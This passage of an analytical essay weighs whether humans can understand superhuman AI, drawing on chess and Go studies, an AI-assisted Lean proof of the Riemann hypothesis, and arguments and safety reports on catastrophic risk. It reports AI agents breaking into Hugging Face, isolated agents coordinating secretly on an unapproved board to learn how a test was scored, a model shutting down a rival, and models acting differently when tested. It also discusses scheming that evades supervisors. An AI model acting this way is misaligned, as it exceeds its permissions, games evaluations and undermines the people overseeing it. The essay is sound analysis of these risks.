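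One puzzle illustrates what they learned. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5 first, tempting Black to drive it away with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn move has slightly weakened Black's king. In one continuation, White can now give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn hadn't moved.

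An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reproduces the grandmaster's comment that the bishop move is "clever as it provokes" the pawn. That explanation uses only ordinary chess vocabulary. People already knew how to provoke weaknesses and sacrifice queens, but the way AlphaZero combined these ideas surprised the grandmaster. Schut and colleagues suggest that human players habitually associate certain ideas with certain positions, and that AlphaZero does not. They also warn that their verbal descriptions may not fully capture a concept, and that a truly new concept might need a new word.

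The study was small and had no comparison group that practised on unrelated AlphaZero puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may have improved partly because they had learned to look for strange moves. Their scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. One concept involved preferring space on the board to winning back a lost pawn. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle on this concept before studying it, but missed the move in another puzzle afterwards. According to the earlier version, players in the final round often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

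The study also could not have found a concept that nobody can learn, because Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that they could teach to a weaker version of AlphaZero. They showed that people can learn some concepts that previously only a machine had. Premise 2 is that a superintelligence would use concepts no human could form, and we cannot tell from the study whether AlphaZero has any such concepts.

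"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" includes a rough measure of how much AlphaZero knows about chess that people don't. In one late layer of the network, its representations of positions from grandmasters' games varied along 7,857 independent directions, and those from AlphaZero's games varied along 8,269, about 5 percent more. We shouldn't read much into that figure, because one new idea can matter more than a hundred others.

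### Go players after AlphaGo

Go provides a much longer record. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators, and Schut and colleagues cite it as a prominent example of knowledge that only a machine had. Professionals have since had years to study such moves.

Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move the program would have played instead, and they treated a smaller difference as a better decision. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also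 played previously unseen moves more often, and those moves tended to be better than new moves had been before.

Better decisions do not prove better understanding, because a player could score well on this measure just by memorising the program's usual openings. The increase in new moves is more interesting, and Shin and colleagues suggest that it happened because the programs encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore. If so, people did more than copy AlphaGo's successors, although they may have learned which kinds of move work without learning why.

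### How a proof can be correct before anyone understands it

In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 is not prime by writing it as 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm this without knowing how he found the factors. Something similar happened in November 2026 with the most famous problem in mathematics.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann related their spread to the points where the zeta function equals zero. He conjectured that, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, all of them lie on a single line in the plane of complex numbers, where the real part is ½. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language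 for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, the kernel, starts from a few basic axioms and checks that the reasoning that follows has no gaps. If every step is valid, the conclusion is too. The kernel can check a proof without information about why someone chose a step or where the argument is going, just as we can check Cole's multiplication without knowing his method.

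People could still be wrong about the result if the kernel had a bug. Programmers have therefore written several versions of it in different languages, since the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the checkers used on Alpöge's proof have themselves been proved unable to accept an incorrect argument. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the main theorems rest on only three axioms, all standard.

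The last line might also not mean what people think it means. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out that Lean can confirm that an argument proves the claim at the top of a file, but not that this claim is the Riemann Hypothesis. People have to check that themselves, but fortunately the claim is short. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, shows that two files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 prove it. The day after the release, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

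So mathematicians had to understand a statement from 1859 and a fairly small checking program, but not the 17 million lines. They were in a better position than the shopkeeper with her accountant, because they did not have to trust Claude. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted by ENTER.CO, called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it yet.

That included Alpöge. By his own account, he chose the general approach, combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, but "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He added in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them might make no sense.

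Even without AI, mathematicians sometimes find arguments that they struggle to keep in mind. Quanta Magazine (2021) describes how Peter Scholze finished a proof so complicated that he was not certain it was right. He had kept going to the end because he doubted he could reconstruct the argument in his head later. A year after writing it down, still unsure, he asked an expert in Lean whether a computer could check it.

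### What mathematicians now understand of it

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, also written by Claude. One has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original, and the other has about 300,000 lines and is easier to read. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, a Chinese news report, Sernau first expanded all the definitions into one long, flat argument, which exposed repetitions across separate files. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. The report adds that the final argument made up only 6.6 percent of the original code, and the rest built the mathematical tools it required.

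The original length was therefore a poor guide to how hard the ideas were. Alpöge had also said that a written version would fill more than 250,000 pages, and newspapers repeated the figure as evidence that no human could read it. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he said three days later that he had been joking.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein soon explained the basic argument in 15 steps, as Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports. One central idea is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large. For example, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and lies strictly between −1,000 and 1,000 can only be 0. Claude's argument uses a far more elaborate conflict between divisibility and size to limit how unevenly the primes can be spread.

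*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the proof into three stages. The first and hardest shows that an upper limit on a certain sum over the primes holds on stretches arbitrarily far along the number line. The second shows that a zero to the right of Riemann's line would conflict with that limit. The third uses symmetry to rule out zeros to the left of the line, since each would have a mirror image to the right.

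Alpöge expected one step in the first stage to astonish his colleagues. The argument uses a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and someone had to choose its length. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a length of √X, so a sum up to a million would use a chain of a thousand. Alpöge was amazed, but then asked what else it could have been, as people often do when someone else has a good idea. He couldn't have predicted the step, but unlike the tenth-century man with the blueprint for an air conditioner, he could recognise that it was right once he saw it.

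By the end of November, however, people understood the proof only in part. The second version of Rubinstein's account is 265 pages long, and several intermediate results still lack a proof that researchers can easily follow. Two other write-ups, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, go through the argument in ordinary mathematical language, but AI wrote much of them and no person has reviewed either in full. No mathematician had read all of Sernau's short version either. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* adds that it is too early to say whether the proof contains ideas useful elsewhere.

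Nothing in these accounts looks like a concept that humans cannot form. The elliptic curves, theta functions and Galois representations in the argument are all human inventions. Lean also requires every new term to be defined, step by step, from notions people already have, so an idea that nobody could define this way could not appear in a Lean proof.

That makes Lean a poor place to look for the concepts that premise 2 requires. But a proof in Lean could still be like the explanation that Edward's child could not follow, in which every word was familiar but the whole was too difficult. We can't know after ten days of reading whether the Riemann proof is like that for humans. If mathematicians were still stuck after thirty years, despite simpler versions and help from AI, that would be much better evidence for a limit on what people can understand.

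### Few people saw it coming

Mathematicians had long expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true, but they were surprised that the proof came so soon. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected forecasts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. A week before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof in 2035. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested about a month earlier that it might come in 2050. When someone asked Claude how likely a proof was within the following 40 days, it gave a probability of 0.05 percent and called anything above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated.

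These forecasters had a harder task than the novice who expects to lose to Deep Blue, because she knows its rating, while nobody had a rating for Claude on problems that no one had solved. The forecasters knew what Alpöge and Claude would be trying to achieve if they took up the problem, but not whether they could achieve it. Vingean uncertainty makes us more confident of an outcome only if we already know roughly how capable the agent is, and with a rapidly improving AI we may learn that only after it has succeeded.

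### A counterexample of 216 characters

Four months earlier, Alpöge and Claude had settled another old question with a result short enough to fit in a social media post. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns functions built from polynomials, such as the one that turns the pair (x, y) into (x + y², y). Another polynomial function can undo this one, because if the new pair is (u, v), then y = v and x = u − v². The function's Jacobian determinant, which measures how much it stretches or shrinks space around each point, equals 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial function can undo the original.

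The Jacobian conjecture is false. Human Progress reports that the counterexample is only 216 characters long. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) independently confirmed the counterexample with Isabelle, another proof checker, by July 20, within about a day of Alpöge's post.

Fortune (2026) described AI as settling mathematical questions one by one and "reaching places where the human mind can't follow". That description fits the Jacobian result poorly, since a patient student who knows some calculus could check it by hand.

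Mathematicians would still like to know why the counterexample works. A polynomial is a sum of terms such as 3x²y, in which 3 is the coefficient and x²y is the monomial. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen showed that some simple properties explain which monomials appear in the counterexample, but they could not explain the coefficients. Tao also used AI to help him understand the result, according to The Algorithmic Bridge.

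The Riemann proof was too long for anyone to read and the counterexample fits on a postcard, but in both cases people knew that the answer was right before they could say why. The counterexample may not have a deeper explanation, just as nobody expects a deep reason why Cole's two factors are those particular numbers. When we can't explain a machine's answer, we may be missing a concept, or there may be no simpler explanation.

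### Authors who can't explain their own papers

If a computer can verify a result, a mathematician can publish it without understanding it. Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields medalist, warns in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that AI could deprive mathematicians of the direct experience of understanding.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted an experimental rule that every paper for its 2027 conference must come with a video in which an author explains the work. One reason the organisers give in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* is that AI has made it much easier for people to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

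The rule assumes that an author who makes the effort can understand an AI's result, which seems reasonable for most of today's papers. But if no author can understand some correct results, a conference that accepts only what its authors can explain might reject a valuable theorem, much as Conitzer's ants ruled out the antifungal drug. Alpöge might have struggled to make such a video on November 20. Such caution is less harmful in mathematics than it was for the ants, because waiting a few years for someone to understand a theorem does less damage than leaving a fungal infection untreated.

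### When the answer key is wrong

In physics, a machine was recently right where the people marking its work were wrong. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for 50 unpublished research problems with definite answers. A world expert would typically need about a day or less to solve a problem in their own field, and much longer for one in a neighbouring field. One problem, for instance, required finding a paper about black holes in five dimensions, adapting its equations to four, and solving the new equations numerically.

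The best of the five AI agents tested, based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50 problems for an average of less than $3 each. The weakest solved 21. Without web access, Astra still solved 46, which suggests that it has memorised much of the physics literature. With web access, it failed only on a problem that asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, where the intended solution relied on a loose reading of the question.

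At first, Astra seemed to have failed several more problems. When Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts who had supplied them, the experts found and corrected subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and Astra's answers turned out to be right.

The experts could understand where they had gone wrong, so this case doesn't suggest that Astra's reasoning was beyond them. It does show that a machine is hard to measure when it is better than its examiners. If 5 of the 50 reference answers had been wrong and nobody had noticed, a perfect agent would have scored 90 percent. The experts had a reason to recheck an answer when Astra disagreed with it, but not when Astra had made the same mistake. Some of the experts had used AI when solving their own problems, which makes shared mistakes somewhat more likely.

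No single physicist could have marked the whole test. Some thirty specialists contributed the problems, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that anyone has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of them. Astra's breadth therefore already exceeded that of any individual, though not that of physicists as a group.

### Work that nobody can mark

The test included only calculations whose answers people could check. Physicists also have to decide which questions are worth asking and turn them into calculations, and Chandra and colleagues think current agents are worse at this. In their experience, agents they asked for new problems concentrated on details that a person might find uninteresting, but they say they have not measured this.

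Their judgment of today's agents is probably right. But if a much more capable machine proposed a research programme that looked dull to every physicist, the machine might have poor taste, or it might have seen something important that they had missed. With no known answer to check against, the physicists might have to follow the programme for twenty years to find out which.

In chess, Go and mathematics, people can recognise success even when they don't understand how the machine achieved it. A beginner can recognise checkmate, and a computer program can check a formal proof. There is no comparable test for a plan to reform a country's pensions. Its effects would take decades to appear, other events would influence them, and people would disagree about which effects were good. Machines may also be less capable at such work. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models able to solve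 the hardest problems in mathematics might be much less capable outside mathematics and coding, and might struggle to plan a wedding.

The machines in these cases are also far less capable than the one Urban imagined. AlphaZero surpasses people only at board games. Claude needed Alpöge to choose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, and Astra's problems would have taken the right expert about a day. A defender of the incapacity claim can accept that people learned from all three and still expect people to learn little from a superintelligence.

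Schut and colleagues recruited some of the world's best players for their chess study because they thought such players might be able to learn AlphaZero's ideas with help, though not alone. A beginner who studied the same puzzles might have learned nothing. The champions' progress therefore shows that they were close enough to AlphaZero in skill to learn from it, but not how close the best human minds would be to a superintelligence.

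## What does the dispute change about catastrophic risk?

People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe often say that a superintelligence would be beyond our comprehension. A sceptic can reply that if nobody can model a superintelligence, nobody can forecast that it will be dangerous, and people who predict human extinction know no more than people who predict a golden age. Urban's chimp could not have predicted that the builders of the skyscraper would also clear forests, or that some of them would set up reserves for chimps.

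The objection that our ignorance undermines predictions of safety as much as predictions of harm succeeds against anyone who argues that a superintelligence will kill us simply because we can't understand it. But it doesn't show that building one would be safe. If a stranger hands you an unlabelled pill, you have no grounds for saying it is poisonous, but you would be unwise to swallow it, because you can change your mind after refusing it but can't undo a poisoning.

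The decision would be harder if you had a fatal illness and the pill might be a cure. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a choice of this kind for governments considering a treaty against building superintelligence. A government that signed could withdraw later, but until then it would give up economic, military and medical benefits, and it might fall behind countries that had not signed. A government that refused could also sign later, unless the catastrophe came first. Ignorance about a superintelligence can therefore be a reason for caution, depending on what we would give up by being cautious, but it can't justify assigning a high probability to disaster.

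### Forecasting the end without the means

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. They can't base such a confident forecast on ignorance, so they reason like the novice who expects to lose to Deep Blue. They don't claim to know how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, and they expect it to use means that nobody has thought of.

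This is Vingean uncertainty applied to the whole world. In chess, though, everyone knows what the engine is trying to do, and nobody knows what a superintelligence would want. To see how much this matters, it helps to split the argument into parts. Barrett and colleagues offer one interpretation of it, with four claims that must all be true:

1. Developers can reach superintelligence with current techniques.
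2. Machines trained in this way will not have goals compatible with human survival.
3. A superintelligence with such goals will overpower human oversight.
4. The first failure of this kind is final, because nobody is left to learn from it.

Someone who gives each of the argument's four claims a 90 percent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give the conclusion about 66 percent. At 70 percent each, the conclusion gets about 24 percent. So people who find every claim plausible can still disagree widely about the conclusion.

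None of the four claims is the incapacity claim. People can debate the first by looking at how AI has improved with more data and computing power. The fourth rests mostly on what extinction means and the worry that a misaligned machine would hide its goals until it was too late to stop it. The third comes closest, because nobody can prepare a defence against a weapon that nobody has imagined. But a weapon can surprise us without involving a concept we can't form, as air conditioning would have surprised the man from the tenth century. The third claim could therefore be true even if premise 2 of the incapacity argument were false.

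The comparison with chess seems to fail for the second claim, which is about the machine's goals. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that we don't need to know the goal, an argument Barrett and colleagues summarize as "indifference suffices for lethality". It relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that whatever its goal, a machine that didn't care about us would probably take energy and raw materials even if we needed them to live, and would have reason to make sure nobody could interfere.

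We can sometimes make a confident forecast without knowing the exact result. Someone with one of ten million lottery tickets can be almost certain that hers won't win, even though she has no idea which one will, because she knows that only one ticket wins and that the draw doesn't favour hers. Similarly, if only a tiny share of possible goals leaves room for people, and training selects among them more or less blindly, we should expect a bad goal without knowing which one. But developers are trying to steer training towards goals that are good for people, using human writing, human feedback and many tests, so the forecast depends on how badly they fail.

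There is some evidence about how they might fail. One experiment that Barrett and colleagues list used CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end. When researchers moved it, the trained agent often ran past it to the end of the level. They had rewarded the agent for getting the coin, but it had learned to go where the coin used to be. Barrett and colleagues note that people dispute how far such results apply to language models.

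Both sides of this disagreement use ordinary ideas, and the next experiment could count against either one. The claim that we lack the concepts to conceive of a superintelligence would not help Yudkowsky and Soares here, and a strong version would weaken their argument. If a superintelligence's goals could be described only with concepts we can't form, we would have less reason to believe that it would want energy and raw materials.

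The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose doesn't depend on the incapacity claim either. It would prohibit work that materially advances towards superintelligence, on the grounds that nobody knows when further progress would produce it. Someone who thought we could describe a superintelligence might share that uncertainty about timing.

### Enough copies of minds like ours

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they all had that goal. His argument for catastrophic risk therefore does not depend on superintelligence.

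There could be a great many copies of a human-level AI because training a model takes vastly more computing power than running it. Suppose that training the first such AI takes 10^30 operations, and running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computers that did the training could then, in the same amount of time, do the equivalent of running one copy for 10^16 seconds. That is about 320 million years, or 320 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky estimated several hundred million copies. If each copy needed a hundred times more computing power, there would still be more than three million, over twice the number of people on active duty in the American armed forces. Karnofsky thought such a population could earn money, recruit human allies and set up computers in places nobody was watching, even though it started without bodies.

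Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described something similar in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), calling it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He imagined millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, each working ten to a hundred times faster than a person. But his essay was mostly hopeful. He thought such a country might fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten.

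So the same description can support either hope or fear because, like the profile of the imaginary superintelligence, it leaves out the machines' goals. Karnofsky's argument therefore needs a separate reason to think that the copies would turn against us.

A sceptic can't dismiss this argument by calling superintelligence a fantasy, and can check each step by asking how many chips exist, how much computing power a copy needs, and whether copies would cooperate. There is already some evidence on the last question. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how a test was scored, so the incident is evidence of coordination but not of any wish to overthrow anyone.

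Arguments about familiar kinds of mind also cover dangers that could arrive before superintelligence. Barrett and colleagues point out that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves out catastrophes involving less capable systems, such as those caused by malicious people or the gradual weakening of institutions. A government that prepared only for superintelligence might overlook them.

People may take the comparison too literally and, in picturing a hundred million clever employees, also picture human weaknesses. Human conspirators quarrel, get tired and reveal secrets, so a conspiracy of millions would soon leak. Copies of one model might do none of this, or they might all share a flaw that made them easy to stop. Defences that would hold against a country of geniuses might also fail against a mind with options nobody has listed, the same problem Conitzer's ants had when they wrote their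 instructions.

### When the yardstick is a person

Developers already compare their models with people to argue that the models are safe. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument supported by evidence) about scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals. Google DeepMind argued that its models lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming when used inside Google. One premise was that a supervised AI can't cause such harm unless it is as good as the best humans at acting undetected.

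Barrett and colleagues tried to reuse this argument for an imaginary company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people in factories and laboratories. RobotCorp wants an AI agent based on DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write its software. The team found many objections. An AI might use strategies that no human would, so a comparison with humans could understate the danger. It might act too fast for its supervisors to respond, even if it hid its actions badly. It might also try huge numbers of options until one worked, without understanding any of them.

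Chilson and Schwitzgebel's idea of strange intelligence would lead us to expect such problems. These problems count against measuring a machine by the nearest human, a common way of applying the sufficiency claim. But they don't show that human concepts are inadequate, since the team stated all three objections using ordinary ideas such as speed and trial and error.

The team could not make a convincing case for using the agent on RobotCorp's software. They added safeguards, such as monitoring the code it wrote and making the robots more resilient to faulty code. They also replaced the decision about whether to use the agent with a less dangerous one about whether to pay for developing the safeguards and gathering evidence about them.

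### What the person who decides has to grasp

The trial tested a way of making sure that whoever approves an AI system understands enough to do so. Barrett and colleagues worry that companies are in a hurry and that AI can now write a safety case that reads well without anyone understanding it. They would require the decision-maker to sign a statement that begins "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D". She would have to support it by explaining the argument in her own words, tracing its reasoning, predicting how it would hold up if circumstances changed, raising objections to it, and saying how she would revise it.

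She would also list everything she does not understand and note whether her decision depends on each item. The shopkeeper could do this for her tax return. She doesn't understand how her accountant chose the allowances, but that doesn't matter if she only wants to know how much to set aside for the bill. It matters more if she must sign a declaration that the return is correct. She can then still rely on the accountant, but she has to say why she trusts him.

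A decision-maker has to ask whether her decision depends on something that nobody can grasp, but she doesn't have to settle whether humans can conceive of a superintelligence. The decision to run a superintelligence might depend on its goals, which nobody knows how to inspect reliably, while refusing to run it would not require anyone to follow its reasoning. Barrett and colleagues suggest that an inability to understand a highly advanced AI may itself be worth knowing, and they say we should stay open to the possibility that "our concepts and imagination might be insufficient". The incapacity claim, if true, would then be a reason to withhold approval, even if nobody could say what the missing concepts were.

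The method is still largely untried. Barrett and colleagues designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but haven't given them to anyone. They also admit that relying on experts is harder to justify for a superintelligence, because nobody has experience with a machine that doesn't exist yet.

Barrett and colleagues distinguish unbuilt machines that resemble existing ones from those without precedent. Regulators often approve designs before anyone builds them, using what engineers know about earlier models, tested components and established theory. For a system without precedent, people have only analogies, historical comparisons and theories that experts still dispute, and Barrett and colleagues put superintelligence in this category. Defenders of the sufficiency claim might reply that if a superintelligence is a million fast copies of something like today's models, it is just the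 next version of a familiar product, and tests of today's models are good evidence about it. But if it would think with concepts we lack, those tests could be badly misleading.

Barrett and colleagues recommend deploying novel systems gradually, so that people learn as they go. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that this works only while mistakes are survivable, since nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone.

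### Asking for claims that a computer can check

People who can't follow a machine's reasoning might still be able to check its conclusions, as mathematicians did with the Riemann proof. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) proposes extending this to other important decisions. An AI that recommends something with serious consequences would have to state the claims that matter most in a form that a computer can verify. A general or a central banker would then depend less on how persuasive the machine was.

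Park accepts much of the incapacity claim. He doesn't expect people to meet a superintelligence as intellectual equals, or guardrails written by weaker minds to hold it forever. But he says the "first-contact problem" begins much earlier, when institutions get used to acting on recommendations whose reasoning they can't examine. He argues that the United States should therefore keep training mathematicians, even if machines can already do research-level mathematics, because he sees understanding as a capacity distinct from the proofs that mathematics produces.

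He acknowledges that his proposal has limits, since a valid proof can start from false premises or answer a badly worded question. In one case he describes, researchers asked an automated system to translate an AI's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős into Lean. Lean's library lacked some of the necessary mathematics, so the system filled the gaps with placeholders that passed the computer's checks but proved nothing. People who knew the subject could see what was wrong.

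In July, Park took this as evidence that computer checking will always require human expertise, because people have to build the libraries. That part of his argument is now weaker, because most of the code in the Riemann proof consists of mathematical tools that Claude built for itself. People still had to check the statement of the theorem, but mathematicians had agreed on its meaning for more than a century. People have not agreed on what a good outcome would be in a war or a financial crisis, so computer checking would help least with some of the most dangerous decisions.

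Park cites as evidence a small neural network that researchers trained to do clock arithmetic, in which five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. When they analysed it, they found that it had learned to treat addition as rotation around a circle, using the mathematics of waves that Joseph Fourier developed two centuries ago. Nobody had taught it this method, and Park points out that the researchers could recognise it only because they already knew Fourier's mathematics.

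If the network had used mathematics that nobody had discovered yet, researchers might have seen only noise in the same numbers. A machine could therefore hide a dangerous plan from its inspectors without intending to, just by using ideas they didn't know. Missing concepts can create this danger even if humans are able to learn them later. Mathematicians might eventually discover the same ideas and use them to interpret the network, so the example is a better argument for slowing down than for giving up on understanding machines.

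### How long "not capable enough" lasts

The companies that build AI mostly act as if the sufficiency claim were true. They measure what a model can do and judge whether it falls far enough short of what a catastrophe would require. Someone who accepted the incapacity claim would trust any list of dangerous abilities less, and would prefer to restrict what the machine can affect, or not to build it.

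Anthropic's ratings show how the measuring approach has gone so far. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that in October 2025 the company argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible, and that the same would hold for some future models. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic misalignment from "very low" to "low". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* connects the change with behaviour in extreme tests. In one, several agents competed in a shared workspace, and Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival.

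Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the August rating by claiming first that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and then making further claims about the models' alignment and the safeguards around them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), all members of METR, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They thought the report fell well short of ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

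Jurkovic and colleagues' judgement depends on how capable AI systems are now, so it will have to be reassessed as they become more capable. Similarly, a zookeeper who lets visitors hold a tiger cub because it weighs four kilos may be making a sensible decision, but she will have to weigh it again next month. The judgement would last longer if it rested on good evidence that the systems would stay safe as they became more capable.

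According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate and adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

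Suppose Anthropic's models had been twelve months away from a dangerous level of ability at the old pace of progress. At twice that pace they would reach it in six months, and across METR's range they would reach it in four to nine. Anthropic's report covered the models it had on July 15, and Jurkovic and colleagues published their review 97 days later, on October 20. At the doubled pace, those 97 days would bring as much progress as more than six months at the old pace. Nobody knows whether the models were really twelve months away, or whether the ability to sabotage a company in secret improves as fast as the ability to do well-specified tasks.

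Another danger is that AI could speed up AI research so much that people lose the chance to react. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic kept its "low" rating for automated research, but with less confidence than before, because models now score near the top of its best task-based tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a similar problem with tests of behaviour. A simulated office or computer network that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look fake to the next, and models that realise they are in a test may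 behave differently. OpenAI expected them to behave better, but found that the models most inclined to think about how a test would be scored respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Evaluators therefore can't correct for the problem by assuming that models always behave better when they know they are being tested.

Measurement also can't give much warning if abilities arrive suddenly, a possibility Anthropic lists among the limitations of its report. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks the science of these risks is barely established. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for a period of months.

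Barrett and colleagues expect arguments from inability to stop working for the most capable systems, and they cite the stealth that OpenAI's agents showed in the Hugging Face attack. Developers would then need to show either that their safeguards will stop a model that tries to cause harm, or that the model won't try. To show that the safeguards will work, they have to anticipate what the model might do, including things nobody has thought of. Showing that the model won't try requires knowing its goals well enough to predict its behavior in situations nobody has tested. Jurkovic and colleagues did not think that either safeguards or the models' goals were the main reason the risk was low in July.
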